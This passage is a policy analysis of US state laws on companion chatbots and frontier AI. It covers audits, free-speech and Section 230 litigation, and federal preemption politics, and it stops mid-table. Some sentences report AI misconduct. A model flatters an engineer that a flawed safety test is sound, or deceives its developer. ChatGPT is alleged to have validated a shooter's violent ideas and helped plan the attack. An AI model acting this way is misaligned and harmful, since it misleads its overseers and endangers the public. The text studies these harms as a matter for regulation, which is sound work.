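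California does, however, have an audit framework that could be used for both companion chatbots and catastrophic risk. The auditor registry and rules in AB 1405 apply under any state law that requires an independent audit of an AI system or model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*. If California later required audits of frontier developers, the registry and rules could be used immediately. The state would still need to decide what counts as safe enough, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its policy even if the policy is weak. A separate bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in 2026 would have a state agency publish safety standards for AI systems, which could help the state make that decision.

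### What the attorneys general asked for

In a December 2025 letter, 42 attorneys general applied tools familiar from frontier safety to flattery and delusion. The Assembly committee reprints the letter's 16 requests, most of which concern "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The attorneys general gave examples such as validating a user's doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive action.

| Request in the letter | Adam's Law | SB 53 |
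|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Risk assessment | Tests under the developer's own framework |
| Release of safety test results before launch | Not required | Summary at or before release |
| Recall of a model if the company cannot stop dangerous outputs | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits open to regulators | Yes, with limits | Not required |
| Public log of incidents and corrections | Channels for complaints, but no public log | Confidential reports and an annual summary |
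| Freedom for outside evaluators to publish | Not required | Not required |
| Protection for employees who raise concerns | None | Yes, for catastrophic risk |

The letter is not binding, but it matters because attorneys general enforce many of these laws and have broad powers over unfair business practices. It also addresses model development in more depth than any of the four statutes. When a company finds a sycophantic or delusional output, the attorneys general want it to publish the specific changes it makes to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations. They also want companies to separate decisions about model safety from decisions about revenue, and to name executives responsible for harmful outputs.

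A recall power would let a regulator demand that a company withdraw a model after a test or an audit finds a serious problem. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it and restore an older version, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded or stolen. Recall would therefore work well for most chatbots and for frontier models whose weights the company still controls. It would not work after the theft of a dangerous model, which is one of the cases that most worries frontier regulators. SB 1047 took a related approach by requiring developers to describe when they would shut a model down completely. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them only to state whether they could still do so, and the enacted law omits that requirement.

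### Where the two concerns meet in the model

Sycophancy is the clearest overlap. The Assembly committee explains that it arises in post-training, when companies use human feedback to make a model more helpful and people reward replies that agree with them. The same kind of training shapes what a model writes to the engineers who build it. A model that has learned to tell people what they want to hear may assure a teenager that a bad plan is sensible, or an engineer that a flawed safety test is sound. The second error could matter a great deal as companies rely more on models to help test other models.

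Both kinds of law also cover manipulation and false claims of being human, but in very different ways. Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human, professing romantic interest or encouraging a child to hide its use from parents. SB 53 addresses deception of the developer, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes extortion and theft by false pretense. A model that posed as a bank employee to steal money from an adult who had never used a companion app would be manipulating the victim much as such an app might. The rule about children would not protect that adult, and SB 53 would treat the theft as a catastrophic risk only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and the losses could exceed $1 billion.

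Long conversations create a problem for every safeguard that depends on training. Peart and colleagues found that some models almost stopped meeting support workers' standards when users revealed distress gradually. A user could similarly seek help with a weapon through small, innocent-looking requests. Adam's Law requires an operator that turns on memory for 16- and 17-year-olds to have effective protection against "degradation" of its safety measures, and gives limits on long conversations as one example. SB 53 has no such provision, though a developer could cover the subject in its framework. A testing method developed for chatbots would transfer easily to catastrophic risk, since evaluators can spread either kind of request over many messages and compare the result with a single direct question.

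### One problem or two?

The best argument that child safety and catastrophic risk are the same problem is that companies train a model's behavior rather than write its replies. They test the model and hope that the tests represent what will happen in use. When a chatbot encourages a child's isolation or a model deceives its developer, the developer has failed to produce the behavior it intended and to notice in time. Child safety is the easier case. The harmful behavior is common enough to study, clinicians can help recognize it, and a company can see within weeks whether a change has worked. If a developer cannot stop its model from flattering teenagers under these conditions, regulators have good reason to doubt its assurances about rarer and more dangerous behavior.

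The best argument against using the same legal tools is that catastrophic risk depends mainly on capability. A small, outdated model can do great harm to a lonely person but may know too little to help anyone build a weapon, while a much more capable model might treat every child well and still be able to break into a power company's network. The remedies also differ, because protecting model weights from theft doesn't help a user in crisis and a gentler tone won't stop a skilled attacker. A company could pass a rigorous child-safety audit without having done any of the work that makes a frontier model safe.

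The second argument is more convincing for weapons that people develop and cyberattacks they carry out with a model's help. The first is more convincing for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behavior and from training that did not have the intended effect. SB 53 covers both kinds of risk, so a legislature could reasonably adopt the chatbot laws' approach to testing behavior and write separate rules about dangerous knowledge and security.

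Treating the two as entirely separate also leaves some serious harms covered by neither. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded dozens in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Court filings summarized by the Assembly committee allege that ChatGPT validated the attacker's violent ideas and helped with the planning. OpenAI had banned the account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but did not alert the Canadian police. If the attack had happened in California, SB 53 would probably not have covered it, because helping to plan a shooting is not one of the three things that make a risk catastrophic under that law. Adam's Law would not have covered it either, even if it had been in force, because its rule against encouraging violence protects only users under 18. Two months before the attack, the attorneys general had asked companies to publish a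 protocol on whether and when they would report threats of violence to the police.

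## What the courts have allowed

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a companion chatbot law, and neither NetChoice nor the Computer and Communications Industry Association, two trade groups that often sue over state internet laws, appears to have challenged one. But judges have decided cases about social media, AI-generated images and one companion app, and these give some idea of which duties would survive. A requirement to show a notice with a hotline number would probably survive, but New York's ban on flattery and personal opinions is much more likely to be struck down.

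### Whose speech is a chatbot's reply?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to forbid or require speech. If a chatbot's reply is protected speech, a law that bans replies because of their content normally has to pass strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass. If the reply is not speech, the state needs little more than a sensible reason.

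A court's answer would also affect rules outside companion chatbots. A judge who treated a chatbot's flattery of a teenager as protected speech would have to start from the same premise when reviewing a rule against helping users build a weapon. The state might still win the weapons case, because few interests are more compelling than preventing mass deaths. But it would have to defend the exact wording of its rule with evidence, which is scarce for catastrophes that have not happened.

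The law professor Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that laws that make advanced AI safe will have to limit what models can "say", so it matters a great deal whether those limits face strict scrutiny. He thinks they should not, because nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when a model replies. The model has no rights, the company has neither written nor foreseen the reply, and the user has only asked for it.

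Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection take a similar view in their analysis of SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law. They rely on Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School, who wrote that AI has no more First Amendment rights than a toaster and that the government can stop an AI that is "operating on its own". Sunstein also warned that restricting an AI's speech might violate people's rights. Most of the disagreement is about when it does.

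*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) was a Supreme Court case about Texas and Florida laws on how social media companies moderate posts. The majority generally treated a platform's editorial choices as protected, even when an algorithm carries them out. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered a platform that lets a large language model decide which posts to remove. She doubted that a person would have made an expressive choice there, since technology may "attenuate the connection" between the removal and anyone's right to speak. Her opinion does not bind other courts, and it concerned removing posts, not writing replies.

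Applied to chatbots, her reasoning could help either side. Nobody at OpenAI picks the words of a particular reply, but OpenAI trained ChatGPT to follow its guides on responding to distress, so human choices are unusually easy to find in the replies that companion laws regulate. The awkward result would be that a company that shaped its chatbot's manner carefully had a better free-speech defense than one that hardly tried.

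The committee's analysis also quotes *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by the law professor Eugene Volokh and two co-authors, for the point that AI programs have no self to express. The quotation is misleading on its own, because Volokh and his co-authors are inclined to think that the First Amendment protects AI output. They base this partly on the rights of the companies but mainly on the rights of users, who want to read the output and use it in their own speech.

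The right to receive information is well established. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign senders. Someone who asks a chatbot about contraception or a banned book has a comparable claim, regardless of how the software produces its answer.

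This is the hardest argument for the states to answer. If a state barred chatbots from criticizing its governor, few people would accept the law on the ground that no human had written the criticism. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, similarly warned in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that leaving output unprotected would open the door to "any manner of viewpoint based restrictions". Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, rejected this, arguing that a chatbot's output is not meant to communicate a person's thoughts. His reply addresses the speaker's rights but not the listener's.

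Listeners' rights protect some of the conduct that companion laws target less strongly. A child has little interest in hearing a false claim that the software is human, but a stronger one in hearing which of two poems is better. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that children have free-speech rights of their own. It also rejected the state's research because the studies showed a correlation, not that the games caused harm. Virginia's legislative researchers found a similar weakness in the evidence on chatbot design. The California committee's staff nevertheless doubt that courts will decide a child's right to information covers text from a machine calibrated to keep the child engaged.

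In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editorial control. Mei concludes that this approach protects AI output despite its harms. Technology companies would want that conclusion, but Mei regrets it and wants courts to rebuild the doctrine so that it stops working as a general veto on regulation.

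### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the wrongful death suit that Sewell Setzer's mother brought in federal court in Florida. Character.AI asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss it, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, she let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. She also ruled that the company could still assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the output.

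A Florida judge declined to dismiss the case against Character.AI on First Amendment grounds. Courthouse News, a legal news service, overstated the decision in its headline, "Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment". The California committee cites the article and writes that the judge "rejected" the First Amendment defense, which is true only in the sense that she let the case continue despite it. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. Character.AI could have raised the defense again once both sides had produced evidence about how the chatbot works.

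The case settled in January 2026, so it never reached that stage or an appeals court. The decision does not bind other judges, but it may have had a considerable practical effect, because it showed other families that a suit over a chatbot's replies could survive a free-speech defense long enough to bring a company to settlement talks.

### Rulings on similar laws

Nobody seems to have sued over a companion law, for several plausible reasons. Nine of the twelve that Tobey and colleagues compared do not take effect until 2027. OpenAI publicly supported Adam's Law, and few companies would want to be known for fighting a suicide hotline notice. New York's Article 48 is a more likely target because it takes effect on 1 January and goes much further.

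In the meantime, these rulings on other state laws are the best guide.

| State law | What it requires or bans | Result | Similar chatbot rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 976 | Restricts personalized feeds for minors; age checks | Partly upheld for now, September 2025 | Age checks |
| Colorado, HB 24-1136 | Health warnings to minors on social media | Blocked, November 2025; state appealed | Notices and warnings |
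| Arkansas, Act 901 | Bans social media features that a company knows will cause harm | Blocked, December 2025 | Duties based on foreseeable harm |
| Virginia, SB 854 | Daily limits on minors' use of social media | Blocked, February 2026 | Time limits |
| Texas, app store law | Proof of age to download an app | In force during appeal, June 2026 | Age signals |
| Ohio, social media law | Restricts minors' access to social media | Appeals court sided with the state, June 2026 | Age checks |
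| Nebraska, Parental Rights in Social Media Act | Age checks, parental consent and a parents' dashboard | Blocked except for the dashboard, June 2026 | Age checks and parental controls |
| Minnesota, "nudification" ban | Bans tools that make fake nude images of identifiable people | On hold during appeal, October 2026 | Bans on AI output |

Most of these are preliminary rulings. A judge who blocks a law at this stage has decided that the challenger will probably win, and may rule differently after hearing the evidence.

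### Notices and warnings

A state can usually require a company to disclose information that is "purely factual" and "uncontroversial" if the requirement serves a legitimate interest and is not too burdensome. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* predicted that the notices in SB 243 might face a challenge under this test. Most of them should pass because they state facts, such as that the user is talking to software or that 988 is a crisis line.

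Of the notices in SB 243, the warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. It is a judgment about a product, like the health warnings that Colorado wanted social media companies to show. Judge William Martínez found that Colorado's requirement probably violated the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). The reminder to take a break has a similar problem because it is advice. But both notices are much milder than a statement that a product damages children's health.

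Trade groups are already using the Colorado decision elsewhere. In its complaint against Minnesota's warning labels, NetChoice (2026) calls the Colorado requirement "materially similar" and quotes *Chiles v. Salazar*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about a Colorado law on what licensed therapists may say to minors. That precedent could matter more for chatbots than for warning labels, since many of the rules in Adam's Law and Article 48 concern supportive conversation with a child. *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) reported a challenge to California's social media warnings in October. NetChoice sued New York over similar warnings on 13 November (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*), about two weeks after Governor Hochul signed Article 48. If these suits succeed, the basic AI notice and the hotline referral should still be safe, but legislators will have less room to add warnings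 about the effects of using a chatbot.

### Bans on what a chatbot may say

Bans on content are more vulnerable to legal challenge than the other two kinds of duty, notices and process rules. If a chatbot's replies are speech, a rule against flattery or romantic interest restricts that speech because of its content and would probably face strict scrutiny. Article 48 is the hardest to defend because its bans on flattery and personal opinions are so broad. Adam's Law requires only reasonable measures against "excessive" praise, which gives a court more reason to think the legislature tried to restrict no more speech than necessary.

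Rules against encouraging suicide or sexual contact are more likely to survive a court challenge. The committee's staff argue that a human adult would probably face criminal or civil liability for saying most of what the June draft covers to a child. This argument is persuasive for self-harm and sexual material but much less so for flattery, since no law punishes an adult for praising a child too much.

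FIRE, a free-speech group, would let the states regulate less. It holds that the government cannot regulate chatbot speech for being misleading or harmful, just as it cannot regulate other expression on those grounds. It also objects to S 5668, a separate New York bill that would shut down certain companion bots for 24 hours after a user expresses possible self-harm. That bill is probably the source of the mistaken belief that Article 47 contains such a suspension.

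The Minnesota case comes closest to testing a ban on AI output. The state's law prohibits companies from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original didn't show. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot and image generator Grok, sued days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment.

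Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law in September because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He did not decide the free-speech question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The company had waited almost three months after the law passed, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes Frank's statement that it would have moved faster if it had really feared such harm.

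On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cites CBS. There is therefore no way to tell whether the judges thought AI images were protected speech, considered this law too broad, or disagreed with Judge Frank about the delay. But the law passed with only one dissenting vote and targets images that almost nobody defends, so the order suggests that even a popular ban on AI output may not survive.

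### Duties to assess and report

Requiring companies to write risk assessments can raise legal problems, even if it looks safer than banning certain replies. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked the impact assessments required by the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The court concluded that they probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies act as censors for the state and give opinions on whether lawful content could harm children.

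The risk assessment in Adam's Law also requires a company to judge whether content could harm children, because severe psychological harm is one of the four covered harms. An opponent could cite the 2024 decision directly. California could reasonably reply that Adam's Law concerns a company's own product rather than what other people post, that its covered harms include financial loss and intrusions on privacy, and that the operator does not have to publish the assessment or file it with the state. But the Arkansas ruling is another warning. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reported that the court found a ban on knowingly harmful features would prohibit a substantial amount of protected speech. Connecticut's rule against chatbots that are foreseeably capable of harming minors also depends on what a company can predict about its product.

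Frontier rules such as SB 53 are probably in a stronger legal position because they concern whether a model can help build a weapon or evade its developer's control, which a company can test without judging whether a conversation is good for a child. But SB 53 also makes developers publish their frameworks and risk summaries, and compelled publication raises its own First Amendment question. xAI recently sued to block Colorado's AI Act, a general law on AI systems, and NetChoice praised the suit for opposing what it called unconstitutional mandates on editorial discretion. A ruling in that case could affect process rules for AI more than any case about a chatbot's replies.

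Conduct rules and process rules also depend on different legal questions. If the Supreme Court held that chatbot replies are not speech, bans on flattery would become much easier to defend. Requirements for risk assessments and safety frameworks would not, because employees write those documents and their writing is undoubtedly speech. Similarly, a ruling that protected chatbot replies could leave SB 53 almost untouched.

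### Time limits and age checks

The Virginia decision makes the time limits in Adam's Law harder to defend. Virginia's law limited children under 16 to an hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changed the setting, and the default limits in Adam's Law have almost the same structure. Virginia argued that it was regulating only the time and manner of speech and had tailored the law to protect children from addictive features, but the judge still granted the injunction (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026). The court based its analysis on *Moody* (DLA Piper, 2026). California could answer that a companion chatbot is a product rather than a forum for other people's speech, but that argument depends on how the law classifies a chatbot's reply, which is unsettled.

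Age checks have done better, especially on appeal. The Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce its app store law and said the state would probably win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026). That decision is encouraging for California, whose chatbot law relies on an age signal from the device or app store. The Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio the same month, a decision the blog Techdirt attributed to moral panic about social media. The trial judge in Nebraska ruled against age checks but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's posts and messages, as MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reported. Parental controls may therefore be easier to defend than checking everyone's age.

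California's SB 976 matters most for Adam's Law, because an appeal over Adam's Law would also go to the Ninth Circuit. In September 2025, that court refused to block SB 976's age checks, as the Daily Journal reported. It also found that NetChoice had not shown that personalized feeds are protected expression. That leaves open the possibility that some automated output is not speech, which is close to Barrett's suggestion in *Moody*. On 6 November, the court declined to rehear the case, according to NetChoice. A week later, Meta, TikTok and Google filed their own suits. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025) reports that each suit challenges the law only as it applies to that company. Such suits give judges evidence about a specific product. A challenge to a chatbot law may have to take the same form, since SB 243's definition covers products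 as different as Replika and ChatGPT.

### Section 230

Section 230 could give companies a second defense. This federal law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Whether it covers a chatbot depends on who provided the reply. The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

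On that wording, the company seems to be at least partly responsible for what its chatbot writes, because it trained the model and no one else composed the sentences. The company could respond that the user supplied the prompt and that strangers wrote the training text. This defense is most plausible when a chatbot quotes or closely summarizes a web page, as a search engine does, and least plausible when an invented character tells a teenager that it loves him.

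No court had decided the question by October 2025, according to Peart and colleagues, and no appeals court appears to have settled it since. Two rulings on deepfakes are of limited help because they involved material that people shared on a platform, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies. A federal judge in California held that Section 230 overrode one of the state's deepfake laws, the Daily Journal reported. A judge in Minnesota rejected the same argument against that state's law on election deepfakes, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

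If Section 230 did cover chatbots, it could block many private suits under SB 243 and wrongful death claims that depend on what the chatbot wrote. It would have much less effect on duties to check ages or report to the state. A company that defends a reply as its own protected expression under the First Amendment will also struggle to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided it. In 2024, another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, used this reasoning against TikTok, holding that the company's recommendations were its own expression and so fell outside Section 230.

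### What states and families have sued over

The main lawsuits over chatbots have relied on law that predates the companion chatbot statutes. *Garcia* went forward as a product liability case. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI for product liability, negligence and unfair business practices in August 2025, before SB 243 became law. No court appears to have decided a claim under SB 243 or Article 47. Some of the private suits pending against OpenAI may include a claim under SB 243, but the best-known deaths occurred before it took effect, and a statute normally applies only to conduct after that date.

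States have also sued chatbot companies. Kentucky filed the first state suit over chatbot harm on 8 January 2026, accusing Character.AI of preying on children and leading them to self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Neither state is among the twelve with a companion chatbot law, so both suits must rely on other laws.

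Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Suing a company for misleading people about its product is a standard use of consumer protection law. Only three states had companion laws in force at the time, so at least five of the eight attorneys general had no such law to enforce. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for younger users.

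This record suggests that the companion laws add less than their supporters suppose. Attorneys general did not need a special statute to sue over a chatbot's treatment of vulnerable users, and the threat of enforcement under existing law may be enough to change companies' behavior. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported in May that some companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations. Lawsuits may also influence legislation. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, argues that Florida's suit gives other plaintiffs a model and shows legislators which problems they might address.

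But it is too early to call the new statutes redundant. Most were not in force when these suits began, and they cover some gaps in older law. A company that never promised its companion app was safe may not have deceived anyone, but SB 243 still requires it to have a crisis protocol. A family in California can also cite a statute that requires companies to show a hotline number, instead of having to persuade a court in a negligence suit that a careful company would have shown one. Adam's Law requires regular audits, and ordinary consumer law has no similar requirement.

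Consumer protection suits have a clear advantage for the states because an attorney general can win one without a ruling on whether a chatbot's replies are speech. If a state claims that OpenAI misled customers about ChatGPT's safety, the case is about the company's own statements, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. If states keep suing on this basis, courts could take years to decide whether the replies are speech, and legislators would have to write further rules on model behavior without knowing the answer.

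## Have these laws helped or delayed frontier bills?

No state has clearly passed a frontier law because it already had a companion chatbot law, and no frontier bill has clearly failed because legislators were busy with chatbots. Of the three states with frontier laws, California enacted its frontier law before its companion law, New York did the reverse, and Illinois has no companion law. The best evidence that the two subjects affect each other comes from the federal level. Child-safety groups have helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, but negotiators have also offered child-safety legislation in exchange for overriding them.

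### Which laws came first

In California, the frontier bills came first. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, before any state had a companion chatbot law. He signed SB 53, a frontier bill, on 29 September 2025 and SB 243, a companion chatbot bill, two weeks later. The legislature had considered both in the same session. Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, and Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243.

New York enacted Article 47 in May 2025, and Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act that December. This order is weak evidence that companion laws lead to frontier rules. Article 47 was part of a budget bill, so the vote on it is a poor measure of how many legislators wanted chatbot rules. It had also been in force for only about six weeks when Hochul signed the RAISE Act, so officials had almost no time to learn from enforcing it.

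In 2026, more people worked on both chatbot and frontier bills. Alex Bores, who had carried the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, also carried the state's chatbot bill there. The two bills had different Senate sponsors, Andrew Gounardes for the RAISE Act and, as LaCasse reported, Kristen Gonzalez for the chatbot bill. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worked on Adam's Law and wrote AB 1405, whose auditor registry a later frontier law could use.

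According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which sets up a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, on 9 September 2026. The next day he signed Adam's Law and twelve other bills on children's online safety. California's legislature evidently had time for both subjects, but it works nearly full time and has specialized committees. A legislature such as Utah's, which meets for 45 days a year, may have to choose between them.

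### Twelve companion laws and three frontier laws

The table combines the twelve companion laws that Tobey and colleagues counted with the three frontier laws that the accounting firm KPMG compares. No state appears to have joined either list since.

| States | Companion chatbot law | Frontier law | Party in control when they passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | October 2025 | September 2025 | Democratic |
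| New York | May 2025 | December 2025 | Democratic |
| Illinois | None | July 2026 | Democratic |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | Yes | None | Democratic |
| Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Yes | None | Republican (Nebraska's legislature is officially nonpartisan) |
| The other 37 | None | None | Mixed |

Two of the twelve states with a companion law also have a frontier law (17%), compared with one of the other 38 (3%). That looks like a connection, but three frontier laws are very few. If someone assigned them to three of the 50 states at random, the chance that at least two would land among the twelve is

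$$\frac{\binom{12}{2}\binom{38}{1}+\binom{12}{3}}{\binom{50}{3}} \approx 0.14$$

About one time in seven, then, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong.

Size and party explain the pattern better than companion laws do. California, New York and Illinois are three of the six most populous states, and Democrats controlled all three governments when the frontier laws passed. Large states have more legislative staff and a market that developers cannot easily abandon. California is also home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its legislators hear about frontier models from constituents and lobbyists. These factors would make a state more likely to pass both kinds of law, even if neither law affected the other.

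The ten states that have only a companion law are not good evidence of displacement either. They appear to have passed their laws in 2026, so most of their legislatures have not yet had another full session to consider a frontier bill. Some may also see little point in one, because anyone in Rhode Island can read a safety framework that California requires a developer to publish. A companion law would add more than a frontier law to what a state already gets from California's law, such as a rule its own attorney general can enforce for its residents.

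Companion laws have wider political appeal than frontier laws. Four Republican-controlled states have passed companion laws, while no Republican-controlled state has passed a frontier law. If companion laws helped frontier bills pass, that help would be most valuable in Republican states, where frontier bills are hardest to pass.

### Illinois passed a frontier law without a companion law

Illinois passed SB 315, the frontier law with the strictest audits, without a companion chatbot law and with hardly any opposition. The Senate approved it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs*, which credits NBC News. Illinois did have some experience with chatbots, since Tobey and colleagues list it among the first three states to regulate those that offer mental health care.

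Other frontier laws seem to have helped frontier bills most. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. OpenAI endorsed this common approach as the basis for a national standard built by the states, which it called "reverse federalism". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states have in effect already created such a standard. This fits Sneha Revanur's account that each frontier bill made the next easier to pass, and leaves no obvious role for companion laws.

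OpenAI's position also complicates the theory that companies support narrow protections for children to avoid broader rules. In 2026 the company backed both Adam's Law, a child-safety measure, and SB 315, the Illinois frontier bill. It may have supported both because it prefers a few similar state laws to 50 different ones. If it were using child safety to fend off frontier rules, it would have had no reason to endorse SB 315, unless it thought the bill was mild or sure to pass.

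### Utah's HB 286

Utah came closest to putting the two subjects in one law. In January 2026, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have made frontier developers publish a public safety plan and a child protection plan. The bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), also called for summaries of risk assessments and for whistleblower protections. It would have required developers to report safety incidents to Utah's AI office (Deseret News, 2026).

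Fiefia wrote the bill with help from AI experts and child-safety groups, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The announcement also cited a poll in which 90% of Utah voters supported the bill, though sponsors tend to publish polls with favorable wording. A House committee approved the bill unanimously.

On 12 February, the White House sent Utah's legislative leaders a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Its one-sentence body calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without identifying any clause. Days later, House majority leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which sets it aside without a vote, and the bill never received a final vote.

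The Utah episode gives some support to the view that chatbot laws are a path to frontier laws, because grief over a chatbot death led one father to campaign for the frontier bill. He said that the company behind the chatbot his son Adam had used rushed it out two weeks early to beat a competitor and did not follow its own safety protocols (Utah Public Radio, 2026). A frontier law that requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework is aimed at the same kind of failure.

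But the bill failed despite its child-safety half. The law firm Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) contrasts the White House's opposition with an executive order President Trump had signed two months earlier, which suggested that state child-safety laws would escape preemption. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, called the memo proof that the White House adviser David Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way". The memo is too short to show whether the White House objected to the child protection plans, the frontier provisions or both, but the frontier provisions are the likelier target because the bill closely resembled the RAISE Act.

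A separate Utah bill, HB 438, covered only companion chatbots. News From The States reported in February that it was still advancing while HB 286 was stuck, and no similar White House memo against HB 438 seems to have become public. One advocate worried in Deseret News that legislators were advancing other protections for children after the most important bill had died, which is close to the substitution Anton Leicht feared. HB 438 passed the House 68 to 1 but also failed, falling three votes short in the Senate in the last days of the session, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

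Utah ended the session with neither law. The sequence of events suggests that the White House, not competition from HB 438, stopped HB 286. Utah's experience also gives legislators elsewhere a reason to keep child safety and frontier AI in separate bills, because a popular child-safety provision can fail along with the frontier provisions attached to it.

Florida's experience suggests that leaving out frontier rules may not be enough to get an AI bill passed. Its AI Bill of Rights, SB 482, included a parental consent requirement and limits on selling data. It passed the state Senate 35 to 2 and then died in the House, according to AI Law Wiki. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* names Florida and Utah as states where the administration pressured Republican allies. It is unclear how much that pressure contributed to the bill's failure.

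### The executive order's exemption for child safety

The order that Mintz had in mind is the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, but this one directs federal agencies to work against state AI laws in several ways:

- the attorney general must set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with federal policy;
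- the Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state AI laws and make those states ineligible for some broadband funding;
- two federal commissions must consider whether existing or new federal rules override state requirements;
- White House advisers must draft legislation for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The exemption for child safety appears only in the section on draft legislation, which instructs the advisers not to propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on child safety, among other subjects. So the task force could still sue over Adam's Law, and the Commerce Department could still list it as onerous. The Center for American Progress' *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* argues that the order breaks the administration's promise, partly for this reason.

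The exemption also fits companion laws badly. New York's Article 47 gives adults and children the same protections, and Rhode Island's law adds no duties for minors, so a federal court could reasonably hold that neither is a child-safety law. The exemption would probably cover SB 243's rules for minors but not its general crisis protocol. Frontier laws do not qualify for it. The order also singles out laws that may compel developers or deployers to report information in a way that violates the First Amendment, and opponents could make that complaint about SB 53's published risk summaries.

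Child-safety advocates deserve some credit for the exemption. An article in Tech Policy Press calls it a political concession, made after two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws failed amid a backlash from children's advocates, artists and state legislators. The article argues that the framework the administration published in March 2026 broke the promise of an exemption.

Those two defeats are the best evidence that child safety has helped frontier rules. If Congress had passed the 2025 moratorium, states might have been unable to enforce a law like SB 53. But the wider campaign for children's safety deserves more credit than any companion law. When the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, New York had the only such law, and it had not yet taken effect.

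### What Congress could trade for preemption

Since June 2026, members of Congress and others have drafted several versions of a federal deal that differ in what states would get for giving up some of their laws.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it would enact |
|---|---|---|
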